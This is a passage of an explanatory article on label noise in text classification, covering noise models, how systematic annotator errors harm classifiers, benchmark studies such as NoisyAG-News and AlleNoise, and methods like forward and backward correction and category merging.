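To describe label errors mathematically, one starts with P(*j* | *i*, *x*), the probability that a text with wording *x* and true class *i* gets label *j*. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, define three kinds of noise. Each assumes less about this probability than the one before:

- Uniform noise gives every text the same chance ε of a wrong label and makes all wrong labels equally likely. With *K* classes, the correct label has probability 1 − ε and each wrong label has probability ε/(*K* − 1).
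- Class-conditional noise lets the probabilities depend on the true class but not on the wording. P(*j* | *i*, *x*) then equals *T*ᵢⱼ, the entry in row *i*, column *j* of the confusion matrix.
- Instance-dependent noise lets the probabilities depend on both. Every text can have its own row of probabilities, and the confusion matrix contains only the average row for each class.

Uniform noise has one parameter. Class-conditional noise has *K*(*K* − 1) parameters, which is six for the three labels in the invented example. Instance-dependent noise can have a separate row of label probabilities for every text, so nobody can estimate it without further assumptions.

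### The tipping point

Training adjusts a classifier until its predicted probabilities match how often each label occurs on similar texts. With enough data, it therefore predicts the most common label on such texts. If a text clearly belongs to class *i*, the classifier gets it right as long as the correct label is more common than any single wrong one, which means *T*ᵢᵢ > *T*ᵢⱼ for every other class *j*.

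For uniform noise, this condition becomes

1 − ε > ε/(*K* − 1)

Multiplying both sides by *K* − 1 and rearranging gives

ε < (*K* − 1)/*K*

If errors are spread evenly over the other classes, the limit on the error rate ε is 50 per cent for two classes, 75 per cent for four, 80 per cent for five and almost 99 per cent for the 77 types of request in BANKING77. If all the errors go to one neighbouring class, the correct label is more common than the wrong one only when 1 − ε > ε, so the limit is 50 per cent however many classes there are.

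Suppose there are five classes and 60 per cent of the labels are wrong. If the errors are uniform, the correct label has a share of 40 per cent and each wrong label has only 15 per cent, so a classifier with enough data learns the correct one. If all the errors go to one neighbour, that neighbour has 60 per cent and the classifier learns the wrong label. The table shows the chance that the true label is the most common one among a group of similar texts:

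| Similar texts in the training data | Uniform errors | All errors go to one neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 11 | 64% | 25% |
| 101 | over 99% | 2% |

When label errors are random and the correct label is still the most common, more data helps because it makes that label's lead more certain. If systematic errors make a wrong label more common than the correct one, more data makes the wrong label's lead more certain.

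*Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment close to the limit for uniform noise. Zhu and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to sort news items into four topics. When they replaced 70 per cent of the training labels with random wrong ones, BERT's accuracy fell by only about 10 percentage points. Within each topic, the correct label was still the most common, at 30 per cent compared with about 23 per cent for each wrong label. But they had stopped the training early, and with much longer training BERT memorised the individual wrong labels and its accuracy dropped sharply.

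### Harm below the tipping point

Many texts don't clearly belong to one class, and one-way confusion can affect these long before it reaches 50 per cent. Suppose the wording of a chatbot's answer leaves a probability *p* that the answer is misleading and 1 − *p* that it is accurate. With correct labels, a classifier would call it misleading whenever *p* is above 0.5. With the crowd's labels from the invented example, answers like this one get the two labels with these probabilities:

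- "misleading": 0.50*p* + 0.06(1 − *p*)
- "accurate": 0.40*p* + 0.92(1 − *p*)

The classifier calls an answer misleading only if *p*, the probability that the answer is misleading given its wording, is above 0.86/0.96, or about 0.90. The threshold is this high even though the crowd labels most misleading answers correctly. Uniform errors would leave it at 0.5, because they affect both labels equally.

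When data is limited, errors also do harm below the tipping point. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* found that concentrated errors reduced accuracy about twice as much as uniform ones. With 20 per cent uniform errors, 2,818 training texts were as useful as about 1,098 correctly labelled ones. When the errors put texts in an easily confused class, the same number of texts was as useful as only about 455. Uniform errors at the same rate reduced accuracy by 5.6 points with half of the texts and by 3.4 points with all of them, which fits the prediction that more data compensates for random errors. At 10 per cent, uniform errors had no detectable effect.

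Each of these figures comes from a single training run, and language models wrote both the texts and the labels. The experiment also had no condition in which each class's errors all went to one dissimilar class, so it can't show how much of the extra damage comes from concentrating the errors and how much from the similarity of the classes.

### When the chance of an error depends on the text

If some texts mislead annotators more often than others, the tipping point applies separately to each kind of text that the classifier can recognise. In the invented example, if all 2,500 misleading answers had the same 40 per cent chance of being labelled accurate, a classifier with enough data would classify them all correctly. But in the mixture where half of them are subtle and fool annotators 70 per cent of the time, a classifier that can recognise the subtle answers will call all 1,250 of them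 accurate.

A classifier can be wrong more often than the labels it was trained on. If 20 per cent of the labels are wrong, the errors could be spread over nearly 40 per cent of the texts, each with slightly more than a 50 per cent chance of getting one particular wrong label. A classifier that learned to recognise these texts would predict that label for all of them and be wrong every time. This is the worst case, and only data on real annotators can show how close they come to it.

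### Human and artificial errors in NoisyAG-News

*NoisyAG-News* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) compares human errors with artificial ones on the same texts. The study used 50,000 news items, divided equally between World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology, and treated each item's original news section as its true class. Sixty non-expert annotators worked in three groups of 20, and each group labelled the whole collection, so every item received three labels.

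The groups matched the original section for 77 to 79 per cent of the items. They were most accurate on World and Sports, but often labelled Business items as World, and Science/Technology items as World or Business. Annotators had different habits. One recognised 92.8 per cent of the Business items but only 25 per cent of the Science/Technology items, and tended to choose Business when the two were hard to separate. Another recognised only 29.4 per cent of the Business items.

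From the three labels, Huang and colleagues built three training sets:

- In the 10 per cent version, an item gets its true label if any of the three annotators chose it.
- In the 20 per cent version, the majority decides.
- In the 38 per cent version, an item gets a wrong label if any annotator chose one.

For comparison, they made artificial errors at the same overall rates. One kind matched the confusion matrix of the human labels exactly but fell on random items within each class. They trained BERT on each set and tested it on 7,600 other items, using the original sections as labels. When the training labels had no errors, BERT scored 93.4 per cent.

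| Errors in the training labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 38% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 90.0 | 85.8 | 77.4 |
| Artificial, same confusion matrix | 92.9 | 92.4 | 87.9 |
| Artificial, all to one other class | 92.9 | 92.9 | 91.7 |
| Artificial, uniform | 92.7 | 92.4 | 91.6 |

The last two rows fit the tipping-point argument. Even at an error rate of 38 per cent, both kinds of error are below their limits of 50 and 75 per cent, and BERT loses less than 2 points. Errors drawn from the human confusion matrix do more harm at the same rate, probably because the hardest classes have error rates well above the average.

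With 20 per cent of labels wrong, human errors lowered the score by 7.6 points, and artificial errors generated from the same matrix lowered it by 1.0. A simulation based on the exact matrix would therefore have predicted only about an eighth of the loss at 20 per cent, and about a third at 38 per cent. Four other language models showed much the same gap. At 20 per cent, they scored between 86.3 and 86.9 with human errors and between 92.3 and 92.8 with artificial ones.

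Huang and colleagues also tracked what the models learned during training. With artificial errors, a model at first predicted the original section for most of the mislabelled items, and only later began to reproduce the wrong labels. With human errors, it reproduced the wrong labels from early on. Even on mislabelled items outside the training set, this model predicted the annotators' wrong label more often than the original section, so it had learned which kinds of item people mislabel and which wrong labels they choose.

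### Are the annotators really wrong?

One objection is that the original news section isn't necessarily correct. A report on a software company's profits could reasonably go under Business or Science/Technology, and the newspaper had to pick one. Because the test items also use the original sections, a model that learns the annotators' choice is marked wrong even when that choice is defensible.

The 10 per cent version gives some idea of how common such items could be. An item is wrong in this version only if none of its three annotators chose the original section. On average, annotators were wrong about 22.5 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, all three would have missed the original section for about 1 per cent of the items. Even if all the errors had fallen in two of the four sections, the figure would have been under 5 per cent. The actual figure was about 10 per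 cent, so certain items misled all three of their annotators.

Those items may be misleading, or the newspaper may have chosen the section arbitrarily. In both cases the errors depend on the text, so a model can learn them. Learning them makes the model worse only in the first case, and without experts to judge the disputed items, nobody can tell how much of the 7.6 points is real harm.

A comparison with photographs raises the same doubt. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) collected three labels from Mechanical Turk workers for each of 50,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles. Majority voting reduced the error rate from about 18 to 9 per cent for the pictures, but only from about 22.5 to 20 per cent for the news items. Most people can agree on whether a picture shows a frog, but the border between two news sections is partly a convention.

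BERT's 16-point loss on the 38 per cent version isn't representative of ordinary crowd data, because no real project would deliberately pick the wrong label whenever one was available. The 10 per cent version is also artificial, since building it requires knowing the true class. Only the 20 per cent version resembles what a project would get from majority voting.

The gap between human and artificial errors also varies from task to task. Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024), in *NOISEBENCH*, ran a similar comparison on finding names of people, places and organisations in news articles. They used six sets of training labels with real errors, and matched each with artificial errors from the same confusion matrix. Real errors did more harm in five of the six cases, but the average gap was only 2.5 points. (The scale is F1, which combines the share of names found with the share of marked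 names that are right.)

| Source of the labels | Real errors | Artificial errors, same matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 89.8 | 93.7 |
| Crowd, majority vote | 70.5 | 72.4 |
| Automatic rules | 65.9 | 63.1 |

With correct labels, the model scored 94.0. The matrix predicts almost none of the damage from the experts' mistakes but more than 90 per cent of the damage from the crowd's. This may be because the crowd's most common mistake was to overlook a name. A matrix can represent such a large one-way confusion well, and if annotators overlook a type of name more than half the time, a model will learn to overlook it too. The artificial versions also contained slightly more errors than the real ones, so the comparison somewhat understates the gap. A confusion matrix can therefore miss most of the harm, as it does in NoisyAG-News, but it does not always do so.

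### Measured and true accuracy

A project that tests its model on crowd labels may not notice the damage. Chong and colleagues, whose tweets had part-of-speech labels from both experts and a crowd, also studied what happens as errors become more common. They replaced up to 20 per cent of the expert labels in several ways. Some of the replacements were uniform or followed a confusion matrix. The others came from people:

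- Dissenting label: replace randomly chosen labels with ones that disagreeing annotators had given.
- Dissenting worker: choose one annotator at random and use all of that person's disagreeing labels, then add another annotator's until there are enough errors.
- Crowd majority: use the crowd's majority label where it differs from the experts' label.

Chong and colleagues trained a language model at each error rate and measured its accuracy against both the corrupted labels and the experts' labels. With uniform and class-conditional errors, accuracy against the experts' labels stayed high at every rate. With human errors it fell steadily, and for the more realistic kinds they report that accuracy against the corrupted labels appeared to rise at the same time. Reidsma and Carletta had predicted such misleading scores from simulated data.

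The crowd-majority scores described earlier support a gap between measured and true accuracy better than they support a rise in measured accuracy. Measured accuracy was 89.3 per cent, well above true accuracy. But a model trained with only 5 per cent errors, taken from individual annotators, had a true accuracy of 92.8 per cent. With no errors, true and measured accuracy are the same, and would presumably be at least that high. Measured accuracy therefore probably fell too as errors went from 0 to 20 per cent, but much less than true accuracy.

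### Finding errors by their loss

Chong and colleagues also found a simple way to look for wrong labels. One trains a language model on the task and then calculates its loss on each text that it hasn't seen:

loss = −ln P(given label | text)

The loss is about 0.1 if the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.9, and about 3.9 if the probability is 0.02. People then check the texts with the highest losses first.

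When 5 per cent of the part-of-speech labels were errors from individual annotators, checking the top 5 per cent of the list uncovered 65 per cent of the errors, and checking the top 10 per cent uncovered 88 per cent. On film reviews from IMDb, Mechanical Turk workers rejected the recorded label for 68 per cent of the reviews that the method flagged. When its inventors applied confident learning to the same reviews, the figure was 41 per cent, but they used a much weaker language model. Chong and colleagues found that confident learning added little or nothing when combined with the stronger model.

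The method was much less useful for the crowd's shared mistakes. These made up about 20 per cent of the labels, and checking the top 41 per cent of the list uncovered only 64 per cent of them, compared with the 41 per cent that checking as many labels at random would have uncovered. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar difference with BERT. When errors were uniform, a wrong label had a higher loss than a correct one more than 90 per cent of the time. The losses of wrong and correct labels overlapped much more when the errors came from automatic rules, such as one that assigns a news item to "Africa" if it mentions an African country.

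The ranking by loss can fail on the mixture of subtle and clumsy answers if a classifier gives the subtle ones a probability of 0.7 for "accurate" and 0.2 for "misleading". Of the 1,250 subtle answers, 875 have the wrong label "accurate", with a loss of 0.36. Another 250 have the correct label "misleading", with a loss of 1.61. A person working down the list would reach all 250 correct labels before any of the 875 wrong ones, and might change some of them to "accurate" to agree with the crowd.

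### Large language models

The models in these experiments are small by current standards. A larger model starts with much more information about language and the task, so it could depend less on any particular label. But it might also be better at recognising the texts that mislead people, and so learn the crowd's mistakes more precisely.

Studies from 2026 give only a partial answer. Li and Sen (2026), in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, trained three models to classify reviews as positive or negative after reversing some of the labels at random:

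| Model | No errors | 20% reversed | 30% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion parameters) | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

None of the label errors in these tests came from people. With two classes, a wrong label can only go to the other class, so the limit is an error rate of 50 per cent. All three models lost a lot of accuracy as the error rate approached that limit, though the largest model lost the least. The largest model scored higher with 30 per cent errors than with none, which suggests that individual results vary by several points.

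Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, did use human errors. Annotators judged whether chatbots' answers were faithful to a source document, and a majority vote on each sentence settled the final labels. Chen and colleagues then made 15 per cent of the training labels wrong, using two of Chong and colleagues' methods as well as random reversals, and trained Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, to detect unfaithful answers:

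| Training labels | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Final labels | 72.7% | 0.663 |
| Errors from individual annotators | 69.8% | 0.638 |
| Errors from randomly chosen disagreements | 68.4% | 0.632 |
| Random reversals | 73.2% | 0.631 |

Human errors reduced accuracy and random ones didn't, but all three kinds of error reduced F1 by about the same amount. Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that errors which depend on the text hinder detection significantly, but in their results section they report no significant difference between the kinds of error. They also chose the threshold at which each model labels an answer unfaithful by maximising F1, which can raise or lower accuracy. The task was hard enough that individual annotators were right only about 77 per cent of the time, so some of the "errors" taken from dissenting annotators may have been correct.

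In the same study, wrong labels had almost no effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chen and colleagues gave it three labelled examples in its prompt instead of training it on the labels. Its F1 score was 0.692 with correct labels and between 0.685 and 0.692 with wrong ones. With so few examples, a model has little opportunity to learn the annotators' habits, although it keeps any biases it already had.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that human labelling errors still matter. The task is to choose the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence, and neighbouring senses are often nearly identical. The researchers had leading language models relabel SemCor, a standard hand-labelled training collection, then retrained three older systems on the new labels, changing nothing else. All three improved by several F1 points on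 test sets that had not been relabelled.

Philippov and colleagues' result suggests that the training labels were part of the reason published scores in this field stayed between about 79 and 83 per cent for years, which many researchers had attributed to the limits of the models. The result doesn't show how much of the effect came from systematic confusion and how much from random slips, because relabelling removes both. The new labels may also be easier to learn simply because one model applies the definitions more consistently than many people do. The correct labels for the hardest cases are unclear, since three professional lexicographers who reviewed them reached a kappa of only 0.54.

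These results fit the pattern from the smaller models, but they don't establish that it holds in larger ones. For BERT, Huang and colleagues compared human errors with artificial ones drawn from the same confusion matrix. Neither Li and Sen nor Chen and colleagues made this comparison, so their results can't show how much of the harm from human errors the matrix would fail to account for in a larger model.

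## Correcting for confusion in training and in the labelling task

A team that knows its annotators' confusion matrix can correct for their errors during training, and can also change the labelling task so that annotators make fewer mistakes. Correcting during training needs few or no new labels, but how well it works depends on how accurately the matrix describes the errors.

### Recovering the true shares

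In the invented example, the crowd marks 65.95 per cent of the answers accurate, 18.35 per cent misleading and 15.70 per cent false, while the true shares are 60, 25 and 15. Each observed share is a mixture of the true ones. For instance, 65.95 is 0.92 × 60 + 0.40 × 25 + 0.05 × 15. There are three such equations and three unknown shares. If *T* is the confusion matrix, the solution is

true shares = observed shares × *T*⁻¹

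The inverse, *T*⁻¹, looks like this:

| Label | Accurate | Misleading | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Accurate" | 1.146 | −0.134 | −0.012 |
| "Misleading" | −0.938 | 2.188 | −0.250 |
| "False" | 0.104 | −0.402 | 1.298 |

The middle column gives the true share of misleading answers: 2.188 × 18.35 − 0.134 × 65.95 − 0.402 × 15.70 = 25. Each "misleading" label counts for more than two misleading answers because annotators miss half of the misleading answers. The negative terms correct for accurate and false answers that annotators wrongly labelled misleading.

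This recovers the totals but doesn't identify the 1,000 misleading answers labelled "accurate". To train a classifier, one has to correct the loss on each text.

### Forward and backward correction

There are two ways to do this, which *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) calls forward and backward correction. Both start from the usual loss, −ln *p̂*ⱼ, where *p̂*ⱼ is the classifier's probability for the recorded label *j*.

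Forward correction turns the classifier's probabilities for the true classes into probabilities for the labels, and only then compares them with the recorded label:

forward loss = −ln Σᵢ *p̂*ᵢ*T*ᵢⱼ

Suppose a classifier gives an answer a 98 per cent chance of being misleading and 1 per cent for each other class, but the annotator labelled it accurate. The usual loss is −ln 0.01 = 4.6, so training pushes the classifier strongly towards "accurate". With forward correction, the predicted chance of the label "accurate" is 0.01 × 0.92 + 0.98 × 0.40 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.40, and the loss is only 0.91. If annotators label 40 per cent of such answers accurate, the corrected prediction already fits the labels, so training does not push the classifier to change. After training, one leaves out the matrix and uses *p̂* directly.

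Backward correction keeps the classifier's probabilities as they are and combines the losses for all the classes, using the row of *T*⁻¹ that belongs to the recorded label:

backward loss = Σᵢ (*T*⁻¹)ⱼᵢ × (−ln *p̂*ᵢ)

For example, the classifier might assign a misleading answer probabilities of 0.2 for "accurate", 0.7 for "misleading" and 0.1 for "false". With the correct label, its loss would be −ln 0.7 = 0.36. The backward loss is 1.77 if the annotator chose "accurate", −1.30 for "misleading" and 3.01 for "false". Annotators choose these labels with probabilities of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10, so the average backward loss is also 0.36.

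Patrini and colleagues prove that this average is always right if *T* is known and has an inverse. For forward correction, they prove only that the best possible classifier is the same as with correct labels, though the loss itself may differ during training. Either method would return the threshold to 0.5 in the invented example, where one-way confusion meant that a classifier called an answer misleading only if the probability was above 0.90.

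One of their experiments resembles the invented example. They reversed 40 per cent of the labels for one kind of film review, positive or negative, and 5 per cent for the other. They then trained two small networks and tested them on correct labels:

| Training method | Simple network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58.1% | 71.4% |
| Forward, matrix known | 80.9% | 84.7% |
| Backward, matrix known | 82.1% | 83.6% |
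| Forward, matrix estimated | 73.0% | 84.2% |
| Backward, matrix estimated | 77.0% | 82.3% |
| No added errors | 86.7% | 87.8% |

The corrections recovered most of the lost accuracy when the researchers drew the errors from a matrix, as the method assumes. Real errors were harder to correct. Training on a million photographs of clothes with labels taken from online shops gave an accuracy of 68.9 per cent without correction, 69.1 with backward correction and 69.8 with forward correction, even though the matrix came from trusted labels. Training on 50,000 photographs with trusted labels gave 75.2 per cent.

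The best result, 80.4 per cent, came from training on the million photographs with forward correction and then on the 50,000. Patrini and colleagues didn't try the same two steps without the correction, so it isn't clear how much the correction contributed.

A correct matrix can fail when misleading answers include both subtle and clumsy ones. Suppose annotators call subtle misleading answers accurate 70 per cent of the time, misleading 20 per cent and false 10 per cent, and the classifier can recognise these answers. Forward correction with the average matrix then leads it to give them a 62.5 per cent chance of being accurate and a 30 per cent chance of being misleading, so it still calls them all accurate.

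### When two rows are alike

Correction also becomes unreliable when annotators treat two classes in nearly the same way. Suppose the "misleading" row of the matrix gradually turns into the "accurate" row, while the true shares stay the same. The table shows the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) when one estimates the true share of misleading answers, 25 per cent, from 10,000 labels:

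| Misleading answers labelled "accurate" | Standard error of the estimated share |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.9 percentage points |
| 66% | 1.6 |
| 87% | 6.6 |
| 91.5% | 63 |
| 92%, both rows identical | No estimate possible |

These figures assume that the matrix is known exactly. In practice its entries also contain errors, and the inverse magnifies those too.

When the rows are identical, the matrix has no inverse. The labels then show that accurate and misleading answers together make up 85 per cent of the total, but any split between the two fits the labels equally well. Forward correction doesn't compute an inverse, but it has the same problem. A classifier that calls an answer accurate and one that calls it misleading predict the same labels, so the loss is the same for both. Collecting more labels from the same annotators wouldn't separate the two categories.

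Patrini and colleagues suggest averaging a nearly singular matrix with the identity matrix, which describes annotators who make no mistakes. This reduces the sampling error but leaves part of the confusion uncorrected. With equal weights, the estimated share of misleading answers in the invented example would be 20.3 per cent, about three tenths of the way from the observed 18.35 to the true 25.

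### Learning the matrix along with the classifier

Without trusted labels, one can try to estimate the confusion matrix from a classifier trained on the crowd's labels. Patrini and colleagues find the text with the highest predicted probability of the label "misleading", assume it is a perfect example of a misleading answer, and use its predicted label probabilities as the "misleading" row. But in the mixture of subtle and clumsy answers, that text would be a clumsy answer, which annotators seldom call accurate. The estimated confusion would be about 10 per cent instead of 40.

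Estimating the matrix is especially hard with many categories. In a test on pictures in 100 categories, where 60 per cent of the labels had moved to one similar category, accuracy was 17.1 per cent without correction. Forward correction raised accuracy to 68.4 per cent with the true matrix, but with an estimated matrix accuracy was only 15.9 per cent.

Other methods learn the matrix and the classifier at the same time. Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, they use the texts or images as well as the labels. *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* (Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) applies forward correction with a separate matrix for each annotator. Fitting the labels isn't enough, because very different solutions can fit equally well. In the invented example, the fit would be the same if the classifier recognised every misleading answer and the annotators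 erred at the rates in the matrix, or if the annotators never erred and the classifier gave each misleading answer a 40 per cent chance of being accurate.

Tanno and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the trace of each matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace is 2.22 for the invented annotators and 3 for perfect ones, so the penalty favours the explanation in which annotators make more mistakes. The model still has to fit the labels, which limits how many mistakes it can attribute to annotators.

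They prove that it finds the true matrices if the model fits the labels perfectly and, averaged over annotators, texts of each class receive that class's label at a higher rate than texts of any other class do. The invented annotators meet the second condition, since they call 92 per cent of accurate answers "accurate" and only 40 per cent of misleading ones. When the fit is perfect, each diagonal entry of the true matrix is a weighted average of the estimated entries for the same label. As long as the estimated diagonal entry is the largest of these, the true one can't exceed it, so the true matrix has the smallest trace of any that fits the labels.

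The proof also assumes that annotators err independently and that their errors don't depend on the particular item. Tanno and colleagues tested the method on images, where it matched or outperformed earlier methods, even with one label per image. In *An Effective Label Noise Model for DNN Text Classification* (2019), Jindal, Pressel and colleagues trained a noise layer together with a text classifier and found that the layer's starting values and some kind of penalty were critical.

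### Dropping or softening suspect labels

Many methods don't use a matrix at all. They rely on the classifier's own predictions to decide which labels to trust. Some ignore the texts with the highest loss or give them less weight. Others replace the label with a compromise, which the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls label refurbishment:

new target = α × given label + (1 − α) × prediction

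If α is 0.7 and the classifier assigns a probability of 1 to "misleading" for an answer labelled "accurate", the new target is 70 per cent "accurate" and 30 per cent "misleading".

Both approaches work only if the classifier's predictions differ from the wrong labels. If it has learned to classify subtly misleading answers as accurate, dropping the labels with the highest loss would remove correct labels before wrong ones.

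These methods can also do harm when the labels aren't wrong. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) reports that two of them mostly made a detector of machine-written text worse. The paper attributes this to the labels being imprecise rather than wrong, which left the methods no errors to correct.

### Real errors in a marketplace

The largest test of such methods on text is *AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues, 2024), which uses 502,310 product titles from Allegro, a Polish online marketplace. The titles were translated from Polish into English and cover 5,692 categories. Sellers had put 74,094 of the products, or 15 per cent, in the wrong category. Allegro found and corrected these mistakes through customers' complaints and clean-ups by its experts.

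Rączkowska and colleagues also made four versions with artificial errors at the same rate. In one, the errors were uniform. In the others, products moved to the next category on the list, to a neighbouring category in the catalogue (such as from summer to winter tyres), or to categories that a classifier tended to confuse. They trained a language model on each version and tested it on correct labels. The table shows its accuracy without any special method and with two of the nine methods they tried:

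| Errors in the training labels | No special method | Early-learning regularisation | Self-paced learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.85 | 74.81 | 74.85 |
| Uniform | 71.97 | 72.15 | 72.56 |
| Next category on the list | 71.92 | 73.21 | 68.29 |
| Neighbouring category | 71.77 | 73.07 | 67.57 |
| Categories a classifier confuses | 70.75 | 72.02 | 65.58 |
| Sellers' errors | 63.71 | 63.72 | 59.10 |

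The sellers' errors lowered accuracy by 11 points, compared with 3 to 4 for the artificial ones. Early-learning regularisation, which trains the model partly on its own earlier predictions, raised accuracy by about 1.3 points on each kind of class-conditional error, and by 8 to 11 points when 40 per cent of labels were wrong. With the sellers' errors, it gave no improvement, and no other method raised accuracy by more than 0.02 points. Self-paced learning, which ignored the 15 per cent of texts with the highest loss, made the model much worse.

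Rączkowska and colleagues also looked at wrongly labelled products that the model hadn't trained on. When the errors were the sellers' own, the model predicted the seller's wrong category for up to 70 per cent of these products. The share was close to zero for uniform errors and between 2 and 8 per cent for the two harder artificial kinds. Early-learning regularisation relies on the model predicting correct labels before it learns the wrong ones. In the NoisyAG-News study, models trained on human errors reproduced them from early on, which may explain why the method fails here too.

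Specialised and archetypal categories were particularly difficult. Sellers often overlook a specialised category, for example by listing safety shoes under ankle boots or derby shoes, so the model gets few correct examples of safety shoes. People treat an archetypal category as the standard example of a broader group. For instance, sellers list all-season tyres under summer tyres, so the model learns that the summer tyre category includes both. In the invented example, "misleading" resembles a specialised category because half of its answers are given other labels, and "accurate" resembles an archetypal one.

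The errors were also very uneven across categories. More than half of the products were in categories with an error rate below 5 per cent, while 11 per cent were in categories with a rate above 40 per cent. None of the artificial versions reproduced this. One used a confusion matrix, but it described a classifier's errors rather than the sellers'. Some of the extra damage may therefore come from error rates that vary between categories rather than from errors that depend on the particular title.

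None of the nine methods used a confusion matrix, so the study doesn't show how well forward or backward correction would have worked. With 5,692 categories, a full matrix has more than 32 million off-diagonal entries, far too many to estimate from half a million titles.

Sellers also differ from paid annotators because they label their own products, usually know them well, and may care more about buyers finding those products than about choosing the right category. Nobody takes a majority vote of several sellers. The dataset may also exaggerate the contrast between right and wrong labels, because the correct examples were popular products and the errors were ones somebody had noticed. Translation seems to matter less, since the gap between correct and real labels was 11.4 points in Polish and 11.1 in English.

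Replacing wrong labels can work where these methods fail, if a better source of labels exists. Philippov and colleagues used language models to relabel a collection of word senses and found that the original labels overused the first sense in the dictionary, much as sellers overuse archetypal categories. Relabelling 226,036 words cost $866 with one model and $155 with another. Systems retrained on the more expensive labels gained 12 to 18 points on words used in a sense other than the first, and lost 0.5 to 3.3 points on the rest.

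### Merging categories

If annotators can't tell two categories apart, a project can merge them. Merging nearly always improves agreement, but *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026) points out that merging labels can't reduce the overlap between annotators, so the improvement isn't evidence that the merger was sensible.

Philippov and colleagues measured how much of the improvement comes simply from having fewer categories. Three professional lexicographers had chosen the same sense for only 35.5 per cent of 363 difficult words. Merging similar senses raised this to 63.1 per cent and kappa from 0.54 to 0.74. They then merged senses at random 1,000 times, keeping the groups the same size. This raised kappa by 0.09 on average, so nearly half of the original gain of 0.20 did not depend on which senses were merged. The rest of the gain suggests that their groups do combine senses that experts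 confuse.

Merging can also hide real errors. For "negotiation" in the phrase "negotiation text", the three experts chose the activity of negotiating, while three language models chose a discussion meant to produce an agreement. After merging, the two senses count as the same, so the models' shared mistake no longer counts as an error.

In the invented example, a project that used agreement to choose between two ways of merging labels would pick the worse one. Merging "accurate" and "misleading" raises the share of correct labels from 79.7 to 93.3 per cent and kappa between two independent annotators from 0.44 to 0.56, but a classifier trained on the merged labels could not be used to warn people about misleading answers. Merging "misleading" and "false" raises the two measures only to 84.5 per cent and 0.50, but it keeps accurate answers separate from the rest.

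The annotators in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) lost a distinction in this way. When labelling alone, half of them marked certain sentences "ableist but not anti-autistic", but as a group they used only "anti-autistic" and "unrelated". A two-way scale gave the highest agreement but had no label for the milder category.

Merging confused categories sometimes barely improves agreement. In *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two people sorted 1,000 Arabic posts by the kind of anxiety they expressed, and the three most frequent disagreements all involved a catch-all category. Merging it with the category it was most often confused with raised kappa only from 0.38 to 0.40. Kappa was 0.51 on posts that neither person had put in the catch-all category, but that excludes almost half of the data.

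Removing a catch-all category doesn't always help either. In *Why2Speak* (2026), two annotators sorted 120 interventions into types such as "factual correction" and "data provision". Their kappa was only 0.23, even after excluding items that either had marked "none". One annotator used "synthesis and reframing" 36 times and the other 16, so the definitions of the remaining types needed work.

### Asking narrower questions

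Another option is to replace a broad judgement with questions about things annotators can observe. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends distinguishing tasks about surface features, where annotators should agree, from subjective tasks, where some disagreement is legitimate.

Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-Eval*, tested a version of this idea with six physicians, who judged 300 answers to patients' medical questions. The physicians rated some answers as a whole and others sentence by sentence. The table shows their agreement, measured with a variant of kappa:

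| Question | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Is it medically correct? | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Is it relevant to the question? | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Does it mention the risks? | 0.24 | 0.43 |

Rating individual sentences helped with correctness, which a physician can usually check one statement at a time, but relevance depends on the whole answer. Agreement about risks fell back to 0.27 when the researchers combined the sentence ratings into one verdict per answer. Rating by sentence also increased the time per answer from 239 to 460 seconds. Rating three sentences instead of six gave similar results with about half the work.

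This is only partly encouraging for misleading answers. They often mislead by leaving something out, so annotators could check each sentence reliably and still pass the answer. A project could ask separately whether the answer omits a fact that would change the reader's conclusion. But annotators would need to know the missing fact, and the question resembles the one about risks, on which even physicians agreed poorly.

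Splitting the job into stages may also help. In *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025), crowd workers classified comments correctly 72 per cent of the time in a smaller follow-up task, compared with 63 per cent in the preceding one. The tasks were different, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of splitting. Staged questions can also introduce errors, because a wrong answer at the first stage may rule out the right label.

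### Contrasting examples

Instructions usually contain typical examples of each category, but annotators have most trouble near the borders. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) asked Mechanical Turk workers to find cases that the instructions didn't settle. In a task to mark pictures of dogs, for example, it may be unclear whether to include a wolf or a toy dog. The person who set the task then labelled some of these cases and added them to the instructions.

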